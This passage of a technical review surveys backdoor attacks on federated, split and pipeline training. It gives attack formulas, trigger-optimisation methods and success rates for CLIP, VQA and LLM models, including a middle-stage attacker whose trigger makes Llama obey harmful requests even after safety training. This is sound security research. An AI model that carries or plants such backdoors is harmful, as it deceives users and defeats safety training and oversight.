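Early work on federated backdoors looked for a way around the dilution. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, found that simply training on backdoored data did not work, and scaled up the malicious update instead. Let $w_t$ be the current global model, X the backdoored model that the attacker wants everyone to have, n the number of clients, and η the server's learning rate, which multiplies the averaged change. The attacker sends

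$$\tilde{w}=w_t+\gamma\,(X-w_t),\qquad \gamma=\frac{n}{\eta}$$

The attacker multiplies its change by γ = n/η, which the server cancels when it multiplies every client's change by η/n. The new global model is therefore the attacker's model X plus the honest clients' scaled changes. Late in training those changes are small, so the result is very nearly X. With 20 clients and η = 1, the attacker multiplies its change by 20 and needs to take part in only one round.

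An attacker who doesn't know n or η can raise γ a little each round and check how well the backdoor works. Even a γ too small to replace the model can plant a good backdoor. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) gives the same scaling rule for clients with different amounts of data, where γ is the total number of examples divided by the number the attacker holds.

Model replacement is now mainly of historical interest. An update 20 times the normal size is easy to spot, and a server that caps update size removes most of its effect. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement less realistic than sending backdoored updates over many rounds, though a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as honest clients continue training.

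If the server weights clients by the number of examples they report, a client can also gain influence by exaggerating that number, without sending an oversized update.

### Separate noise triggers in a shared prompt

The first attacks on federated prompt learning with CLIP rely on repetition. Khan and colleagues made a quarter of the clients malicious. Each malicious client learned its own trigger, a layer of noise too faint for a person to notice, by adjusting the noise until pictures containing it had embeddings close to that of the target class's name. The client labeled these pictures as the target class and tuned the four shared prompt vectors (2,048 numbers in total) on them and its clean pictures.

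The attack success rate (ASR) varied widely between datasets. It was 93.9% on Aircraft (100 aircraft variants), 41.7% on Flowers (102 species), 34.8% on DTD (47 kinds of texture), 20.6% on Food101 and 16.3% on Pets (37 breeds of cat and dog). Clean accuracy fell by three percentage points on Flowers and by less than one on the other datasets.

Some of this variation is probably experimental noise. In a second set of undefended results, the ASR was 27.3% on DTD and 12.1% on Pets. When Khan and colleagues changed how unevenly the classes were spread among the clients, the rate on Food101 moved between 14.7% and 71.6% without a steady trend. A ten-point gap between two settings therefore doesn't mean much. Aircraft is the exception, with a rate of at least 80% in nearly every undefended variant.

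The attack success rate (ASR) rose with the number of labelled images. The main experiments used eight per class, and with 16 the ASR passed 85% on both Aircraft and Food101. The ASR also rose with the share of malicious clients, exceeding 80% on most datasets once they made up half of the total. Increasing the numbers of honest and malicious clients in proportion made little difference. With 32 clients, the ASR was 89.9% on Aircraft and 46.8% on DTD. This is expected, because when updates are averaged the result depends on the malicious share, not on the number of clients.

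### One trigger for all the malicious clients

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *BadPromptFL*, had the malicious clients work together on a single trigger. Write τ for the noise, p for the prompt vectors, $y_t$ for the target class, and f and g for CLIP's image and text encoders. Each malicious client minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}=-\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x+\tau),\,g(p;y_t)\big)$$

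The first term is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the prompt useful. The second falls as a noisy picture becomes more similar to the name of the target class, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. To reduce the second term, the client alternates between changing the noise, which moves the picture's embedding towards that of the class name, and changing the prompt, which moves the class name's embedding towards those of the noisy pictures. The noise may change each colour value in the picture by at most 8/255, about 3% of the full range.

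After each round, the malicious clients privately exchange their noise and average it, so they all start the next round with the same trigger. The server sees only their prompt vectors. Zhang and colleagues describe the trigger as multimodal, but the one they optimise and test is entirely in the image, so the text-only rate, which was important for two-part triggers, doesn't apply.

Their runs lasted 100 rounds and used six labelled pictures per class. Every client took part in every round. The table gives the ASR for CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder, which both studies used. With "uneven" data, each client holds different classes. The Caltech101 figure for separate triggers comes from the second set of results mentioned above.

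| Dataset | Separate triggers (Khan and colleagues) | Shared trigger, even data (Zhang and colleagues) | Shared trigger, uneven data (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 93.9% | 85.5% | 95.1% |
| Caltech101 (everyday objects) | 58.2% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Flowers | 41.7% | 83.5% | 95.5% |
| DTD | 34.8% | 67.4% | 71.5% |
| Pets | 16.3% | 63.3% | 68.2% |
| Stanford Cars | not tested | 83.4% | 86.6% |
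| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | not tested | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| UCF101 (human actions) | not tested | 90.4% | 95.4% |

When the data was evenly distributed, the attack lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.2 points on any of the eight datasets. The article's tables are more reliable than its prose for Flowers, because the prose mistakenly gives DTD's drop in clean accuracy, from 64.5% to 61.1%, as the result for Flowers. In the tables, clean accuracy on Flowers under attack is 94.8% with this encoder and 91.8% with ResNet-50, the other encoder tested, both with unevenly distributed data.

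Uneven data raised the ASR on seven of the eight datasets in the table. One possible reason is that honest clients with different classes send prompt updates that partly cancel out, while the malicious clients' updates all push in the same direction. But the pattern didn't hold for ResNet-50, where uneven data cut the ASR from 91.5% to 66.6% on Stanford Cars and from 63.0% to 31.9% on Pets. These mixed results make it unwise to assume that uneven data will either raise or lower the risk.

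Zhang and colleagues also varied the malicious share from 10% to 40% on four datasets. The ASR rose with the share and in most cases approached 100% once the share exceeded 20%, while clean accuracy typically changed by no more than two or three points. The backdoor was strong within the first 10 to 20 rounds, which is close to the pace of the simple model above, where a 20% share covers 90% of the distance in about ten rounds. But the attackers stayed for the whole run, so these curves don't show how long the backdoor would last if they left after round 20 and honest clients kept training the same few parameters.

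### Does sharing the trigger explain the gap?

On four of the five datasets used in both studies, the shared trigger did far better. There is good reason to expect this, because if five clients in 20 each train the prompt to respond to different noise, only one client in 20 reinforces any one trigger, whereas a quarter of the clients reinforce a shared one. The difference may be smaller in practice, because every trigger pushes pictures towards the same class name, and a prompt that responds to one may respond to the others.

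But the studies differ in much more than this. Zhang and colleagues trained for longer, kept adapting the noise to the latest global prompt, and started from a version of CLIP trained on a different collection of images. Their noise limit was 8/255, while Khan and colleagues give theirs as 4, presumably also out of 255.

When Khan and colleagues doubled the strength of their noise, the ASR on DTD rose from 34.8% to 51.4%, which is about halfway to the 67.4% that the shared trigger reached with even data. On Pets it fell from 16.3% to 6.0%, so stronger noise explains none of the gap there. Optimising the trigger for longer also had mixed results, with an ASR of 41.8% on DTD and 6.3% on Pets.

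Sharing the trigger therefore plausibly explains much of the gap, but nobody has isolated its effect. An experiment to do so would keep the malicious clients, noise limit and training schedule fixed and change only whether the clients exchange their noise. Lian and colleagues' experiments on divided triggers show how much such a control can change the results. Until someone runs this experiment, it is safest to assume that malicious clients can coordinate, since exchanging a noise pattern outside the protocol takes almost no effort.

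### Would the noise fool a model that nobody attacked?

A more basic doubt about all of these figures is that the noise might also fool an honestly trained model, which would make it an adversarial example and not a backdoor. The image encoder is public and stays frozen, so a noisy picture has the same embedding whether or not anyone has attacked the training run. An attacker can reduce the backdoor loss by changing the prompt, which requires a malicious client, or by changing the noise, which anyone who downloads CLIP can do. Noise that moves the embeddings of most pictures towards that of the target class's name might work without any change to the prompt.

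Keeping malicious clients out of the training run will make the finished model much safer if the attack succeeds mainly because of the poisoned prompt, but not if it succeeds mainly because of the noise.

A simple control would settle the matter by training the prompt with honest clients only, adding the attackers' final noise to the test pictures, and counting how many the model assigns to the target class. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report this. Khan and colleagues' "no attack" results are for clean pictures. Zhang and colleagues' tables have dashes where the honest models' attack success rate would be, and their text gives the rate for untuned CLIP as zero without reporting a measurement.

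Both studies contain indirect evidence that the prompt matters. Khan and colleagues got a higher ASR with more malicious clients, even though each client made its own noise, which extra clients would not have improved. When their filter excluded suspicious clients, the ASR on Aircraft dropped from 93.9% to 7.6%. One defence tested by Zhang and colleagues cut the ASR to 2.1% on DTD and 5.2% on Caltech101, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. If the attackers' noise was still as good in those runs, noise alone rarely worked on the resulting models.

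The same defence left an ASR of 87.8% on Flowers. It may have failed to exclude the malicious clients, or the noise may be enough on that dataset without any contribution from the prompt. The published numbers are compatible with both explanations, so the control is worth running for each dataset.

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to running it in *ShadowFPT*. Their trigger is a visible 32-by-32-pixel patch in the corner of the picture. Before federated training begins, the attacker optimises the patch against frozen CLIP to bring the final embedding close to the target class name and make the encoder's intermediate outputs resemble those for real pictures of that class. During the 20 rounds of training, one malicious client among 20 keeps adapting the patch to the current prompt and trains its own prompt to respond to the patch.

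On Caltech101, the full attack had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 90.4% across nine aggregation rules. The patch optimised in advance had an ASR of 49.8% with no attack during training. A random patch had an ASR of 21.3%. An attacker who never took part in training could therefore achieve more than half of the full attack's ASR.

Even that may understate what the patch can do alone, because the comparison leaves out both the poisoning of the prompt and the continued adaptation of the patch. An outsider with access to the finished prompt could also adapt the patch to it. The missing 41 points could come mostly from the poisoned prompt, mostly from the better patch, or from both. Separating these effects would require testing the final, adapted patch on a prompt trained without poisoning.

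The ASR of the patch without the attack falls to 25.2% with Krum, a rule that keeps the update closest to the majority. Zhai and colleagues therefore call the patch "fragile" under defences, but Krum had no poisoned update to reject. The ASR more likely falls because Krum uses one client's update at a time, which produces a different prompt, and the patch happens to work less well with that prompt.

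These results don't transfer directly to the two studies of faint noise. A visible patch can change its pixels much more than noise limited to 8/255 can, so it can more easily fool a model with no backdoor. But the results do show that an attack on a frozen encoder can get a high ASR without planting much of a backdoor.

### Fixed patterns compared with optimised triggers

Zhai and colleagues also tested older attacks under the same conditions, with one malicious client in 20. Their headline comparison, in which the ASR on Caltech101 rises from 19.8% for the best older attack to 90.4%, averages over nine aggregation rules, most of them defences. The gap is smaller with plain averaging:

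| Trigger | Caltech101 | Flowers | UCF101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 2.1% | 6.9% | 0.8% |
| Fixed pattern blended into the picture (Blended) | 24.5% | 27.9% | 52.4% |
| Trigger optimised during training (A3FL) | 64.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Patch optimised in advance and adapted during training (Zhai and colleagues) | 92.4% | 100% | 100% |

An arbitrary patch hardly works as a trigger, because the frozen encoder was never trained to respond to it and the prompt cannot change that. Walmer and colleagues had the same difficulty with plain squares and a frozen object detector, and optimising the trigger solves it in both cases. Sharing only a prompt therefore protects a run against attackers who reuse a standard trigger, but does little against those who optimise their own.

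The strongest attack was less well hidden on Flowers, where clean accuracy was 63.1%, compared with at least 66% for all the older attacks under plain averaging. An operator who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the difference.

### Larger models that write their answers

Everything above concerns CLIP used as a classifier. Nobody seems to have published a test of a trigger-based backdoor planted through federated fine-tuning in larger vision-language models that generate text. *FedGraph* (2026) describes the effect of backdoors in federated fine-tuning as underexplored even for text-only language models.

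The nearest evidence comes from an attack with a different aim. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) used one malicious client to make a shared model reveal other clients' secrets. Ten clients fine-tuned InstructBLIP (4 and 7 billion parameters) or LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion) on images with questions and answers. They shared only LoRA adapters, which the server averaged over 50 rounds. The attack targeted 100 of the honest clients' medical forms, which contained details such as a patient's social security number.

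The malicious client knew the layout of the forms but not the numbers. It made 100 imitations of each form with wrong numbers and trained its copy of the model to assign those numbers a low probability. When an honest client then trained on the real form, the model memorised the true number as the one exception. The share of secrets an attacker could extract by querying the finished model rose from 1–9% to 86–100%.

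This result shows that one client in ten can have a large, specific effect on a modern vision-language model through an averaged adapter. It is weaker evidence about backdoors, because the attack relied partly on the honest client training on the secret in every round. Honest clients never train on a backdoor's trigger and may weaken its effect.

The evidence on backdoors themselves comes from text-only models. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B with ten clients sharing LoRA adapters. No client was malicious, but some had unknowingly collected poisoned examples, for instance from public datasets, in which a word such as "Firstly" served as the trigger. The attack success rate was between 93% and 99.5% when 10% of every client's data was poisoned, and above 70% when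 2% was.

The result was very different when only a few clients held the poisoned data. When 10% of each affected client's data was poisoned, the ASR was below 1% with one client in ten affected and more than 60% with four in ten. In the latter case, 4% of the total data was poisoned, yet the attack did no better than when 2% was poisoned and spread across all clients. It seems that a client learns the backdoor from a few examples and that further examples at the same client add little, while each additional affected client contributes another backdoored update to the average.

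So dilution can defeat a fixed trigger from a single client that doesn't optimise anything, as it nearly did with the fixed patch on CLIP. The figure below 1% is not the limit for a deliberate attacker, who could raise its poisoning rate, optimise its trigger or scale its update. An operator of a multimodal run should also ask where the clients get their data, since several could download the same poisoned collection of captioned pictures. Whether contamination spreads as easily through pictures as through text remains untested.

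The server can also be the attacker. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies a server that plants advertisements in a question-answering model, so that a medical assistant recommends a particular clinic when the user's question contains a trigger phrase. The server waits until training ends and then fine-tunes the final model itself, so that no later averaging with honest updates weakens the backdoor.

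A server mounting the attack has no client data, and poisoning with unsuitable data can weaken the attack or degrade the model's ordinary answers. In a medical test on Llama-3.1-8B, poisoning with text generated by another language model gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 93% but cut the quality of ordinary answers from 7.7 to 4.7 out of 10. A public medical dataset gave an ASR of only 32%. Real client data gave 95% and kept quality at 7.5. Zhu and colleagues therefore had the server reconstruct approximate training texts from the gradients that clients uploaded. Reconstructing texts from between 5% and 20% of the gradients was enough for an ASR close to 100%, both with full fine-tuning and with LoRA.

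The method was tested only on text. To use it unchanged on a vision-language model, the server would have to recover the clients' pictures as well as the questions about them. It might not need to recover the pictures if public ones were similar enough, which is more likely for street scenes than for scans from a particular group of hospitals.

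## Judging the exposure of split training

Averaging dilutes a malicious client's contribution in federated training. Split training has no such step, apart from hybrids such as SplitFed. Each party keeps its own piece of the model and every prediction passes through that piece, so a change there reaches the finished model at full strength. The attacker's difficulty is that it can't see the other pieces. Write $f_c$ for the client's layers, $f_s$ for the server's, x for an input, τ for the trigger and t for the target answer. The attacker wants

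$$f_s\big(f_c(x+\tau)\big)=t$$

while $f_s(f_c(x))$ stays correct. A malicious client controls only $f_c$ and a malicious server controls only $f_s$, so each has to find out or guess how the other half behaves.

A client that supplies its own labels can plant a backdoor most easily, because it can poison both images and labels as in centralised training. As a baseline for their own attack in *IBAS*, Xi, Peng and Tang (2025) poisoned an image classifier's training data directly, and four kinds of trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.7% to 99.9%. When several clients take turns training, later training by honest clients can weaken the backdoor. Tajalli and colleagues expect this to be a malicious client's main problem, but they still consider the attack feasible.

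### A client that never sees the labels

In vertical training, a passive party has features but no labels. *VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which such a party starts with a single record it knows to be in the target class. The party can't change any labels, so adding its trigger to records of other classes would train the server's model to associate the trigger with those classes. It must therefore work out which other records are in the target class and add the trigger only to records in that class.

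The gradients reveal this. In a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, the error signal for class k is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k}=p_k-y_k$$

where $s_k$ is the server's raw score for the class, $p_k$ is the probability it assigns, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. If the server gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, the error for that class is −0.05. If it gives 0.05, the error is −0.95. The client receives this error after it has passed back through the server's layers, so its gradient tends to be small when the prediction agrees with the hidden label and large when it doesn't. The attacker sends the embedding of its known record in place of another record's. If the gradient stays small, the other record probably belongs to the target class as well.

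On six datasets, four of images and two of bank records, between 90% and 96% of the samples the attacker picked out this way were in the target class. The attacker then added a fixed pattern to 1% of its embeddings. With two clients, each holding half of every image or record, the attack success rate was between 92.8% and 100%, and clean accuracy fell by at most about 1.5 points.

The attack weakens as more clients share the features:

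| Clients | ASR, MNIST (handwritten digits) | ASR, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ASR, ImageNette (larger photographs) | Picked-out records really in the target class, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.7% | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| 4 | 100% | 98.6% | 80.6% | 91.2% |
| 8 | 94.9% | 65.6% | 62.2% | 72.3% |
| 16 | 87.2% | 23.6% | 36.9% | 65.4% |

Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to the attacker's smaller share of the server's input, which is one sixteenth in the bottom row. The last column suggests a second cause. A client with a narrow strip of each picture is worse at identifying the target class, so it puts more of its triggers on the wrong records.

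### Do the client attacks hold up?

Zhao and colleagues re-tested VILLAIN and eight other client attacks in a common set-up, BVBench, using CIFAR-10 and five datasets that they consider more realistic. VILLAIN's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 10.0%, compared with 98.7% in the original study. On KUHAR, a dataset of human activities, VILLAIN failed to plant a backdoor and cut clean accuracy from 62.9% to 12.4%, a drop that anyone would notice.

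Even 10.0%, an average over all ten target classes, may overstate the attack's success. If the average includes inputs already in the target class, a model unaffected by the trigger would also average 10%, because the shares of inputs it assigns to the ten classes add up to 100%. By that measure, VILLAIN was at most eight points above chance on each of the six datasets.

Much of the gap probably comes from the training settings. Bai and colleagues chose their own, whereas Zhao and colleagues used the same settings for every attack and found that the results were very sensitive to details such as the optimiser and the depth of the server's network. A real client can't choose the server's settings, so an attack that needs favourable ones is less of a threat than its headline figure suggests. However, shared settings can suit one attack badly, and a determined attacker would tune whatever it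 controls.

The benchmark doesn't show that clients are harmless. In the same set-up, an attack called BackSplitVFL had an ASR of 72% to 100% on all six datasets, though it lowered clean accuracy on satellite pictures by 9.5 points. It also needs several labelled examples of the target class, while VILLAIN needs one.

Zhao and colleagues object to both requirements. They argue that a passive party has no right to know what the model is for or which records belong to which class, and that none of the nine attacks is feasible without this knowledge. This is convincing for their example of a fitness-tracker maker that supplies data to an insurer, but less so for a radiology department and a pathology department that have agreed to train a cancer classifier together, since both know the task and some patients' diagnoses. *SecureSplit* (2026), which proposes a defence, assumes that the attacker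 has a limited amount of labelled data.

More reassuringly, they also found that whenever an attack worked well, its embeddings were so unusual that a simple statistical score separated them almost perfectly from honest ones. But in *Silent Poisoning*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe two newer attacks, neither of which is in the benchmark, as successful and hard to detect. One uses the gradients the client receives to make small changes to its inputs, and the other pushes the client's embeddings towards those of the target class. Both include a penalty for looking statistically unusual. Until someone tests them on the same benchmark, it would be unwise to assume that effective attacks are easy to detect.

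Zhao and colleagues also found that a backdoor can disappear and return during training. One attack's success rate on vehicle data dropped from 100% to 0% after one more pass over the data, and was back at 100% two passes later. A tester who examines only one saved version of the model could easily miss the backdoor.

### A server that tries to teach the client's layers

Published results on backdoor attacks by a malicious server seem to conflict. Tajalli and colleagues concluded that split learning is highly resistant to such attacks. Later attacks succeeded, including one in which the server had less information than in their study.

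The server in Tajalli's study had a great deal going for it. It held the labels, knew the design of the client's layers, and had its own dataset of the same size and kind as a client's. The trigger was large, an 8-by-8-pixel square in pictures 28 or 32 pixels wide. The server ran a hidden "surrogate" client on poisoned pictures alongside the honest ones, and trained on a mixture of the two losses:

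$$L=\alpha L_{\text{honest}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{poisoned}}$$

The first attack reached an attack success rate (ASR) of up to 100% on handwritten digits. It mostly failed on pictures of clothing and small photographs, apart from isolated results as high as 79% when the client held very few layers. In a second attack, the server passed the client's activations through a network trained to make them look poisoned, but its ASR was close to zero in almost all settings.

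Tajalli and colleagues explain the failures by what a gradient can teach. For a weight w in the client's layers that multiplies an incoming value a to help produce z, the update is proportional to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,a$$

The server chooses the gradient $\partial L/\partial z$, but the client computes the activation $a$ from its own clean image. An honest client never processes the trigger during training, so the server can't make that client's layers learn what a poisoned client's layers would.

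Another weakness of the mixed loss is that the poisoned loss depends on the surrogate's activations and not on the honest client's, so its gradient with respect to the honest client's activations is zero. If the server follows the formula, the honest client receives only its ordinary gradient multiplied by α, which carries no information about the trigger. The attack could then work only through the server's own layers, and only if the honest layers preserved the trigger in a form that the server's layers could detect. Tajalli and colleagues similarly attribute their success with digits to images so simple that a few honest layers preserve the patch. When they shrank the trigger to 4 by 4 pixels, the ASR was at most 30% even on digits.

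Their argument rules out an exact copy of a poisoned client, but not every useful change to the client's layers. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025) describes an attack called FSHA, in which false gradients reshape a client's layers until the server can reconstruct private inputs from the activations. According to *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), Yu and colleagues used a similar method to plant backdoors, by forcing the client's activations to resemble those of a model prepared in advance. When Xi and colleagues re-ran an attack by Yu's group, the ASR was between 84% and 100%, but clean accuracy was at most 57%, compared with 87% for a model trained without the attack.

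### A server that learns how the client encodes the trigger

Xi and colleagues also studied an attacking server that holds the labels, and their attack succeeded on CIFAR-10, where Tajalli's had mostly failed. The server uses public pictures of the same kind as the client's to train a "parrot" model that imitates the client's layers. It runs pictures with the trigger through the parrot, swaps the resulting activations into the batches that honest clients send, and labels them as the target class. The server's layers then learn to recognise the trigger in roughly the form a real client would send it.

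The attack success rate (ASR) was between 77.9% and 98.6% for four kinds of trigger. Clean accuracy was at least 84.2%, compared with 87.2% without an attack. Tajalli's surrogate method reached an ASR of no more than 17.6% in the same experiment. His second method reached 45% to 92%, but clean accuracy fell to about 10–13% on a ten-class task, which made the model useless. Xi and colleagues report an ASR of nearly 90% for their own attack with only 2,000 public images. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because their tables give both 84.3% and about 72% for one trigger in what appears to be the same set-up.

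The attack's success depended heavily on how closely the parrot imitated the client, which had three convolutional layers. A simple patch had an attack success rate (ASR) of 14.1% when the parrot had one layer, 94.3% when it had two, and 96.9% when it had three. A subtler trigger, which bends the picture slightly, had an ASR of only 2.5% with two layers but 84.3% with three.

*Dullahan* (Pu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) goes further, with an attack that doesn't interfere with training. It targets the U-shaped split, in which clients keep their labels and the last layers. The server follows the training protocol and records the activations it receives. Afterwards, it builds an imitation of the client's early layers from a public dataset about a tenth the size of the training set, and uses it to estimate how the trigger, a small white square, would change the activations. It then groups its outputs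 into clusters, one per class, and finds the cluster for the target class. It fine-tunes its own layers so that activations with the trigger produce the typical output for that class and all others produce the same output as before.

The ASR was between 75.4% and 100% on digits, clothing and small photographs with three network designs, and clean accuracy fell by no more than 1.2 points. A rough imitation of the client's layers was enough for the attack to work. In one test, the model's accuracy was 81.3% with the client's real layers and 55.5% with the imitation. The ASR on small photographs was still around 70% or more when the server didn't know the design of the client's layers.

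The two attacks depend on changing different layers, which largely explains the contradiction. Tajalli and colleagues tried to poison both halves of the model, but the server controls the client's half only indirectly. Having the labels and more data didn't help their server much, because its layers never learned how an honest client encodes the trigger. Pu and colleagues change only the server's half. Their attack still requires the client's layers to pass the trigger on, which depends partly on where the parties split the model.

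An operator should therefore assume that a server can plant a backdoor, even in a U-shaped split where it has no labels. Watching the gradients won't reveal Pu's attack, because the server sends correct ones throughout training. Testing the model after training would help, but a server that keeps running the middle layers after deployment could alter them after the test.

Vision-language models may make the server's task easier. In Syfullah and Khalil's medical VQA system, the client's layers start from public weights, so the server could build its imitation from the same weights, although the client's layers would drift from them during training. The server also combines the picture with the question, so it could in principle fine-tune its layers on every combination it needs for a two-part trigger, including counterexamples with only one part, though nobody seems to have tried this.

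### The holder of a middle stage

Ersoy and colleagues studied an attack on pipeline training in which the attacker controlled the second of four stages of Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a text-only language model. The other participants wanted to fine-tune the model on conversations about finance, while the attacker wanted it to comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contained a trigger word. The attacker couldn't poison the data because a middle stage handles no text.

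Before the run, the attacker trained the backdoor into a private copy of the public starting model, updating only the stage it would later hold. During the real run, it added the difference between that stage's trained and original weights to its stage in small portions while the ordinary fine-tuning continued. The private copy serves the same purpose as Pu's imitation of the client, but it is a far better substitute because every layer starts out identical to the real one.

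Another language model judged whether the answers to a set of harmful requests were safe. About 80% were safe without the trigger word, and 6% were safe with it. Fine-tuning on finance alone left about 20% of answers unsafe, so the backdoor accounts for roughly 74 percentage points of the 94% that were unsafe with the trigger. The loss on ordinary validation data barely changed.

Ersoy and colleagues then gave the finished model further safety training, and the backdoor still worked on just over 60% of harmful prompts. When the attacker instead added the whole difference at the start, the same training erased the backdoor. The slowly added backdoor may have survived because the other stages adapt to a gradual change, but the experiment doesn't test this.

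A backdoor like this is much harder to notice than earlier attacks on pipelines, which aimed to ruin the model and so showed up in its loss. In *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) point out that each stage depends entirely on the one before it, and argue that an honest stage can't be sure that even a string of zeros results from tampering. Ersoy's attacker passes on the activations that its altered weights actually produce, so a check has to compare those weights or outputs with an honest copy of the stage. The verifier nodes in *SENTINEL* rely on such comparisons.

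The result comes from one small model, one stage and one fine-tuning dataset. The attacker also knew exactly which layers it would get, though it could have prepared for several possibilities with more work. Assistants such as LLaVA feed image features into a language model along with the text, so the holder of a middle stage would receive activations from both. The same preparation on a public copy of the model might produce a two-part backdoor, but that is an inference from the text-only result.

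### The attacks side by side

None of the attacks with figures in this table were tested on a vision-language model. In split training, the only known test on such a model is by Sun and Ochiai, who attacked their own VQA method, BiCSL. Every client in BiCSL has both images and questions.

| Study | Attacker | Data | What the attacker has | Datasets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Client without labels | Images; financial records | One known target-class record; its own features and gradients | MNIST, CIFAR-10, CINIC-10, ImageNette; Bank Marketing, Give-Me-Some-Credit | ASR 92.8–100% with two clients; 23.6% on CIFAR-10 with 16 |
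| Zhao and colleagues, re-test of VILLAIN | The same | Images; sensor and other tabular data; one multimodal set, not image-and-text | The same | CIFAR-10, Satellite, KUHAR, PTB-XL, Vehicle, NUSWIDE | ASR 10.0% on CIFAR-10; 0–55% on the others |
| Li and colleagues | Client without labels | Features divided between parties | Its own features and gradients | Not named in the abstract | High ASR reported; no figures in the abstract |
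| Tajalli and colleagues | Server with labels | Images | Design of the client's layers; as much similar data as a client | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | ASR up to 100% on MNIST; mostly low elsewhere |
| Xi and colleagues | Server with labels | Images | 2,000–10,000 similar public pictures | CIFAR-10 | ASR 77.9–98.6% with 10,000 pictures |
| Pu and colleagues | Server without labels | Images | Similar public data, about a tenth of the training set; in the main tests, the design of the client's layers | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | ASR 75.4–100% |
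| Ersoy and colleagues | Holder of the second of four stages | Text | The public starting model; which layers it holds | Finance-Instruct-500k for fine-tuning; a set of harmful requests | Safe answers fall from 80% to 6% with the trigger; backdoor works on just over 60% of prompts after safety training |

### Pictures at one client and text at another

If one institution holds the pictures, another holds the questions about them, and a server holds the answers, each institution controls one part of a possible two-part trigger. None of the studies discussed here tests this arrangement, so what follows is inference from the results above.

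Neither client can alter both parts of an example, so a client acting alone could teach the server only a one-part backdoor. With only two clients, each supplies a large share of the server's input, and VILLAIN performed best under that condition.

The client holding the pictures would be worse at inferring labels than the client holding the questions. VILLAIN works when records with the same label have similar features on the attacker's side. In VQA, the picture alone often gives little information about the answer. The same street scene may have the label "yes" when the question is whether it shows a bus and "no" when the question is whether it shows a dog. The attacker would therefore learn little by swapping in the embedding of another picture whose answer was "yes".

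The text client is better placed to infer the task because it holds the questions. A question that begins "what colour" narrows the answer to a handful of words, and "is there a fracture" reveals a good deal about what the model is for. Zhao's objection that passive parties don't know the task is therefore weak for this client.

In split training, the client that holds the images can add a trigger to its embeddings after its encoder has finished, so the encoder cannot filter it out. An attacker in centralised training lacks this advantage. Walmer and colleagues, for example, had to optimise their patch because a frozen detector ignored plain squares. Zhao and colleagues found that on satellite images, triggers in the embedding consistently worked better than triggers in the input, whether two or sixteen parties shared the data. The dominance of text over images in centralised training might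 therefore not carry over to split training.

Two clients who collude can do much more than one acting alone. The server sends both the same record IDs, so they can agree on which records each will alter. The counterexamples also keep their correct labels, because neither client can change a label. If the clients can identify enough records of the target class, they could in principle train the server's model to respond only when both parts of the trigger appear together.

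The closest experiment is in *BadVFL* (2023), where two of ten clients each added their own piece of a trigger to CIFAR-10 pictures and activated the pieces together. Both pieces were in images, not text. Zhao and colleagues found that two attackers with the same target reinforced each other, while two with different targets interfered with each other.

It isn't clear that colluding clients would want a two-part trigger. Its main advantage is that users are less likely to set it off by accident, but users can't set off a trigger that exists only in a client's embeddings. Requiring both parts would therefore mainly make the attack more likely to fail.

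If attackers want an outsider to be able to activate the backdoor with an ordinary picture and question, the trigger has to be in the raw data and survive both encoders, and accidental activation becomes possible again. Bai and colleagues showed that triggers in the raw data can work for one client. A patch three pixels wide had an ASR above 98% on the three datasets of small pictures, but on ImageNette the patch had to be 42 pixels wide to reach that level.

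An experiment on this arrangement would need to report the attack success rate with a trigger in the picture client's embeddings alone, in the text client's alone, and in both. It should repeat the test with triggers in the raw pictures and questions, because a backdoor that any user can activate calls for different precautions from one that only a participant can activate.

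## Allowing for the architecture of the model

The attack success rates (ASRs) in the last two sections come from models that differ in size, in how they combine image and text, and in which layers each party trains. Some of these features can be chosen before training, so it would help to know which choices make a backdoor harder to plant. So far the evidence that any architecture is safer is weak, and some of the apparent effects are smaller than the effect of using a better trigger.

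### Larger question-answering models

Walmer and colleagues made the broadest comparison. Their TrojVQA collection contains 840 visual question answering (VQA) models, of which 240 have two-part backdoors, 360 have one-part backdoors and 240 have none. For the two-part backdoors, they used four object detectors and prepared six poisoned datasets for each, three with plain patches and three with optimised ones. They trained ten VQA architectures on each dataset. All the training was centralised, with a poisoning rate of 1%.

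One study concludes that more complex models are more vulnerable. In its example, which uses the smallest detector and optimised patches, the smallest VQA model (22.8 million parameters) had an attack success rate of 88.0% and a text-only rate of 12.2%, compared with 88.6% and 7.2% for the largest (210.1 million).

A ninefold increase in model size raised the ASR by 0.6 points. Across all ten designs with that detector, the ASR stayed between 87.0% and 89.1%. With plain patches, the ASR was 77.3% for the largest model and 77.9% for the smallest. When the trigger was a single word with no patch, the ASR was 100% across 120 models, whatever their size.

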